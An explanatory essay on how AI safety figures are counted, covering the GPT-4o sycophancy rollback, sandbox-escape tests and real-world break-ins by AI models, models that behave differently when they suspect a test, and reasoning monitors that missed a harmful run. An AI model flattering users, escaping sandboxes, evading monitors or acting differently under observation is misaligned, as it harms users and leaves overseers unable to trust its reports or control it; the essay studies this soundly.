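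*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Like crash reports without mileage, recalls show that something went wrong but not how often patients were harmed.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures and data sources people rely on, how they detect declining performance, and what prompts them to act. The request was not guidance and imposed no duties. In November an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices built on generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to some software that advises doctors. A maker has less reason to report harm when the FDA doesn't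 treat its product as a device or chooses not to enforce the rules.

Medicine can measure outcomes well when researchers plan for it. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read either with help from AI or by the usual method, in which two radiologists generally read each scan. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which showed that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure. Those two figures took about two years of follow-up, and the database could not have produced either.

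### What chatbots and agents could copy

Waymo's figures and the Swedish trial both have known exposure, an outcome defined in advance, and a comparison group, which most reports on chatbots and agents lack. Harbour's company already knows its exposure, at least in conversations. It could define an outcome narrowly, for instance as a user needing hospital treatment within seven days of following Harbour's advice on a dose. But Harbour can't detect that outcome the way a car can detect a crash.

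Waymo knows about nearly all its own injury crashes, while the data on human drivers leave many out, so an uncorrected comparison makes Waymo look worse than it is. Harbour's company, however, hears of only a small part of the harm Harbour does, so comparing its complaints with hospital statistics on dosing errors would make Harbour look much safer than it is. To correct for this, the company would need something like NHTSA's estimate of unreported crashes, perhaps from a survey of a random sample of users who had asked about medicines.

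A comparison group is also harder to choose for Harbour than for a driverless car. The obvious alternative to a driverless car is a human driver, but people who ask Harbour about a dose might otherwise have searched the web, guessed, or called a pharmacist. Suppose 60% would have searched, with an 8% chance of a wrong answer, 30% would have guessed, with a 20% chance, and 10% would have asked a pharmacist, with a 1% chance. Their average chance of a wrong answer would be about 11%. If Harbour is wrong 5% of the time, it would roughly halve the number of wrong answers overall, but people who would have called a pharmacist would see their chance of a wrong answer rise from 1% to 5%. A company should publish both results, because the average alone would not show the increased risk for that group.

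Agents that work inside a company are closer to driverless cars, because logs record what they do and employees do similar work with similar permissions. Harbour's company could compare how often agents and staff make a change to its code that damages a live system, but it would have to adjust for the kind of work, as Waymo adjusts for location. Suppose staff cause damage in one of every 10,000 routine changes and ten of every 10,000 risky ones, and make equal numbers of each. Their average is 5.5 per 10,000. If 90% of the agents' changes are routine, the right benchmark is 1.9 per 10,000, the rate staff would have with the same mix of work. An agent that causes damage three times in 10,000 changes would be about 45% below the staff average but almost 60% above that benchmark.

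## Why do reported safety figures and observed harms disagree?

A company's accurate figures can make an assistant look safe even when some of its users come to harm. Often the company and the people reporting harm have counted different things, and sometimes each has seen only part of what the system did. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025, for example, passed OpenAI's checks but lasted only a few days.

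### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday staff could see that it was behaving badly, and late that night they changed its hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints, including reports that the model had supported users' delusions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

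OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to the combined effect of several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor replies that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

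Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this "the wrong call".

None of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy. The blocking safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Neither covered users who wanted encouragement for a bad decision. Reported totals leave out any harm that has no category, however many conversations the company tests.

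Averages can hide harm even when the company measures the right thing. Suppose Harbour's company tries an update on 10,000 users, 100 of whom are in a mental health crisis. Satisfaction rises from 80% to 84% among the other 9,900 and falls from 80% to 50% among the 100. Overall satisfaction rises to 83.7%, so the update looks like a success. Separate figures for the 100 would reveal the problem, if the company could identify them. But even separate figures might miss the harm from a sycophantic model, because people in crisis may like replies that agree with them.

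OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them precisely. Its account is good evidence that the tests missed a change in behaviour, but OpenAI gave no rate of sycophantic replies before and after the update, so it's hard to tell from the account how much harm followed.

### Small rates and large counts

On 26 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Citing the system card Anthropic had published for Claude Opus 5.5 four days earlier, Mills also wrote that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs.

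A low rate can still produce a large count when there are many runs. Mills's sources said that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. At a rate of 1.5%, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 attempts, and 1.3 million would produce about 20,000.

But the 1.5% rate can't explain the tens of thousands of incidents. It comes from adversarial tests in which the model could not finish its task without leaving the sandbox, and most runs are probably not like that. If one run in 50 were, and the model never tried to escape in the others, 1.3 million runs would produce about 400 attempts. The larger figure also covers models from more than one company and many other behaviours, such as setting up message boards and trying to get round monitors. It includes both successful and failed attempts, and both behaviour that testers deliberately provoked and events in the real world. Most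 of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. The sources are anonymous and gave no exact total, so the report is reasonable evidence that investigators have far more cases than the public has seen, but nobody can calculate a rate from it.

Other figures from 2026 have yet other denominators. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test with more than 1,700 scenarios. Each scenario gives a model a routine task in a deliberately flawed sandbox, with something useful outside it, such as a file or a password. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) gives the totals from Anthropic's first search for break-ins, and METR's *Documented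 AI Agent Incidents* is a public catalogue.

| Source | What it counts | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills, on the Opus 5.5 card | Attempts to leave the sandbox | 1.5% | Runs with no solution inside the sandbox |
| O’Rahilly and Kaviani | Looking or reaching outside, by four recent Claude models | 21% to 32% | Siren scenarios |
| O’Rahilly and Kaviani | Using what was outside in a way no reasonable reading of the task allows | 0.6% to 1.6% | The same scenarios |
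| Digital Trends | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | 19 | 122 test runs |
| InfoQ | Runs with a break-in (three incidents) | 6 | 141,006 evaluation runs |
| Anthropic, September | Runs with a break-in (four incidents) | 7 | About 481 million transcripts |
| METR | Cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention | 44 | No denominator |
| Mills | Problematic steps of many kinds | Tens of thousands | No denominator |

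The two rows on break-ins describe almost the same events, but the first gives a rate of one run in about 23,500 and the second a rate of one in about 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. The second search added many records in which a break-in was never likely.

The two sets of tests on Opus 5.5 also disagree. It is one of the four recent models in Siren, so it reached outside its sandbox in at least 21% of the scenarios, 14 times the rate on its system card. Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt the model, and the test counts merely looking outside and leaves out the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports that adding six rules and a description of the sandbox to the instructions cut these attempts by 68% to 96%. Anthropic therefore warns that Siren's rates don't estimate how often such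 behaviour happens in real use.

Such warnings often disappear as a figure spreads. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* reported the 0.6% to 1.6% as the share of cases in which the newer models left the sandbox, when it is the share in which they misused what they found there. This error makes the models look safer than they did in the original report. Mother Jones described the tens of thousands of incidents as behaviour that companies bring about in internal safety tests, although Mills's sources said some had happened in the real world. That description makes the incidents look more artificial than they did in the original report.

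### Models that suspect a test

A test result also misleads if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. Suppose Harbour gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If a new version is suspicious in 70% of tests, up from 30%, the measured rate falls from 7.3% to 3.7%, though customers are no safer. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that companies' safety policies and proposed regulations depend on tests of this kind.

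Siren shows how hard it is to rule this out. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the four newer models said they suspected a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for two older models. The newer models misused the bait in at most 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. O'Rahilly and Kaviani could not tell whether the models held back because they suspected a test or because training had taught them both to voice suspicion and to hold back.

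In the published results, each of the newer models voiced no suspicion in at least 33% of the scenarios. Even if all of a model's misuse occurred in those scenarios, its misuse rate there would be at most 1.6 ÷ 33, or about 5%. That is far below Mythos 5's 25.8%, so voiced suspicion alone can't explain the improvement.

Reported safety figures and observed harms might disagree because models can suspect they are being tested without saying so. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. A fall in voiced suspicion could therefore mean that a model has become less suspicious or only that it has stopped writing the suspicion down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, raises a similar doubt about the card's "very low"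 rating for alignment risk. It argues that the rating relied on questionable measures of behaviour, on tests the model may have recognised, and on AI judges very similar to the model itself. The post concludes that the card is more reassuring than its evidence allows, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects that its environment is simulated. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 break-in as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful on real systems, in which case 30% is too high an estimate of how often they would cause harm there. Or they might wrongly conclude that a real system is simulated, as Mythos 5 did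 during the break-in.

### What searches and complaints leave out

Anthropic's September search covered 481 million transcripts, all from its own records, and did not include the UK institute's tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) had reported on those tests five weeks earlier, and Anthropic stated that its assessment didn't cover the incident involving Mythos 5. Its total of four cases therefore left out one that was already public. Runs that testers and customers carry out elsewhere may not be in the monitored share.

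Monitors can also check a run and miss harmful behaviour in it. When Anthropic replayed the break-ins through its newer monitors, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. But those that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they also accepted the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. A monitoring report would list that run as checked, with no problem found.

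People outside the company miss different cases than the company does. METR's catalogue includes only documented events that meet a strict entry rule, so its 44 entries can't be compared directly with counts in the tens of thousands. Many people who complained about GPT-4o could see that its flattery was excessive, but someone whose delusion it had supported might have found the conversation helpful and had no reason to complain.

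### Did the system cause the harm?

In a lawsuit, a company and a family can disagree without disputing the company's statistics. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages about self-harm. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. It argued that he had been at risk for years, had bypassed its safeguards in violation of its terms, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. No court had tested either account at that point.

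In an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old, who had used Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the mother's claims go ahead, without ruling on whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

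OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of distress can't settle a lawsuit about one person, because they describe a population. But population figures can reveal harm that no individual could prove. Suppose 5 million people ask Harbour about a dose in one quarter, and one in 10,000 people on similar medicines goes to hospital with a dosing problem in any given week. Even if Harbour had no effect, about 500 would go to hospital within a week of asking. If hospitals record 560, Harbour's advice has probably put about 60 people there.

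Nobody can identify the 60 from these totals, so each of the 560 has about an 11% chance of being one of them. In a US civil case, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so every claim would fail on the statistics alone, even though the harm was real. A record of the conversation can change this, for example if it shows that Harbour recommended the exact dose the patient took.

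The estimate of 60 also depends on the comparison group. People who ask a chatbot about doses may be sicker than other people on the same medicines. If their normal rate were 1.12 in 10,000, the expected number would be 560 and Harbour would have added none.

The causes of incidents are easier to investigate when they involve agents, because staff can rerun a model from a chosen point with different evidence. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, was its first account of the break-ins, and at that stage the company thought they were closer to operational failures. Claude's reasoning kept referring to a simulation, and a misconfiguration had left internet access open. By September Anthropic had rerun the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the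 evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often once staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong because they were based only on what Claude wrote. The break-ins still required the open internet connection. But the revised conclusion weakens the case for treating the break-ins as honest mistakes, which matters because Anthropic's risk rating for misalignment excludes honest mistakes.

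### Why counts can exaggerate danger

Incident counts can also make AI systems look more dangerous than they are. Suppose quarterly complaints about Harbour triple from 100 to 300, while its conversations double from 40 million to 80 million and press coverage raises the share of harmed users who complain from 5% to 10%. The number of harmed users has then risen from 2,000 to 3,000, but the number per million conversations has fallen by 25%, from 50 to 37.5. A regulator may still reasonably care more about the additional 1,000 people harmed than about the lower rate.

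The OECD's incident monitor can record one event more than once. An entry dated 10 August 2026, *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, covers unauthorised hacking by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Another, dated 23 August, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, names the same three companies and appears to cover the same episodes. The main new development was an investigation by the state of Alabama, so an official response to the incidents seems to have led to the second entry.

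Companies that search their records more thoroughly also tend to find more incidents. When Anthropic searched its old records, one of the incidents it found dated from January. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in the summer of 2026, while a chart by the date they occurred would spread them over several months. The earlier months might still be missing cases at companies that haven't searched.

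A rising count of incidents may reflect more searching rather than more danger, but this doesn't show that the danger is low. The four break-ins reached real organisations, and more searching can only uncover events that happened.

### Matching records from both sides

The most direct way to reconcile the figures is to link each reported harm to the system's logs. Suppose Harbour's company receives 50 complaints about dosing and can find the conversation for 40 of them. Harbour recommended an unsafe dose in 30 of those conversations and gave correct advice in the other 10. The monitor had flagged 18 of the 30 unsafe recommendations. So a quarter of the linked complaints were wrong about Harbour's advice, and the monitor missed 12 real failures.

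The method assumes that the 10 missing conversations resemble the rest, but they may not if people are more likely to delete conversations about embarrassing or serious subjects. Counting all 10 as safe and then all as unsafe gives a range of 30 to 40 genuine failures among the 50 complaints. Linking conversations to hospital records would find people who never complained, but it would require their consent and probably an independent body to hold both sets of data.

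Capture–recapture goes further and estimates the cases that neither side has seen. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many in a second catch carry a mark. For Harbour, suppose that in one quarter the monitor finds 60 genuine dosing incidents and users report 40, with 12 on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 40 reported incidents, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all incidents, its 60 imply a total of 200:

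total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different incidents, so about 112 are on neither. Correcting the formula for small numbers gives an estimated total of 191, with a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265.

The calculation assumes that both lists cover the same period and population, that staff match the cases correctly, and that being on one list makes an incident no more or less likely to be on the other. The third assumption is the least likely to hold here.

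| What goes wrong | Effect on the overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 200 |
| Staff fail to recognise 4 of the 12 matches | Falls to 8 | 300 |
| The company contacts users after an alert, so some don't bother to complain | Falls to 6, say | 400 |
| Obvious incidents reach both lists and subtle ones reach neither | Rises to about 16 | 150 |

The last row is the most worrying. Suppose there are 300 incidents, 100 of them obvious. The monitor catches 50% of the obvious ones and users report 30%, while the monitor and users each find only 5% of the 200 subtle ones. The lists have 60 and 40 entries, as before, but the estimate is about half the true number.

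Anthropic's two searches show how the formula can mislead when both lists are compiled in similar ways. The first search found three incidents and the second found four, including those three, so the estimated total is (3 × 4) ÷ 3, or four, which implies that no incidents were missed. But both searches used AI models to look for similar signs in the company's own transcripts. Both would probably have missed an incident that left few signs, and neither could have found the UK institute's case. Two lists are most useful when different people compile them in different ways. With a third list, analysts can also check whether the first two depend on each other.

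A company can also compare harm before and after an update. The GPT-4o episode suits this better than most because OpenAI released the new version and then withdrew it. A problem that appears with an update and disappears when the old version returns is less likely to be a coincidence than one that only appears. But the four days the new version was in use are too short to reveal slow harms, and the publicity that prompted complaints began and faded over the same period.

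Harbour's company could allow for publicity by tracking complaints about a topic the update didn't change. Suppose dosing complaints rise 60%, from 0.5 to 0.8 per million conversations, after an update to the medical advice. Over the same days, complaints about tax answers rise 50%, presumably because Harbour is in the news. Publicity alone would then have raised dosing complaints to 0.75, and the update would account for the remaining increase from 0.75 to 0.8, or about 7%. This assumes that the news affected both kinds of complaint equally, which would be wrong if the stories were about medicines.

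All these methods need data that companies hold. METR's agreement with Anthropic over the break-ins gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Such access can help even before an outsider reads anything, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR. But the access works only if the company hands over complete records or the outsider can see enough of the company's systems to notice what is missing.
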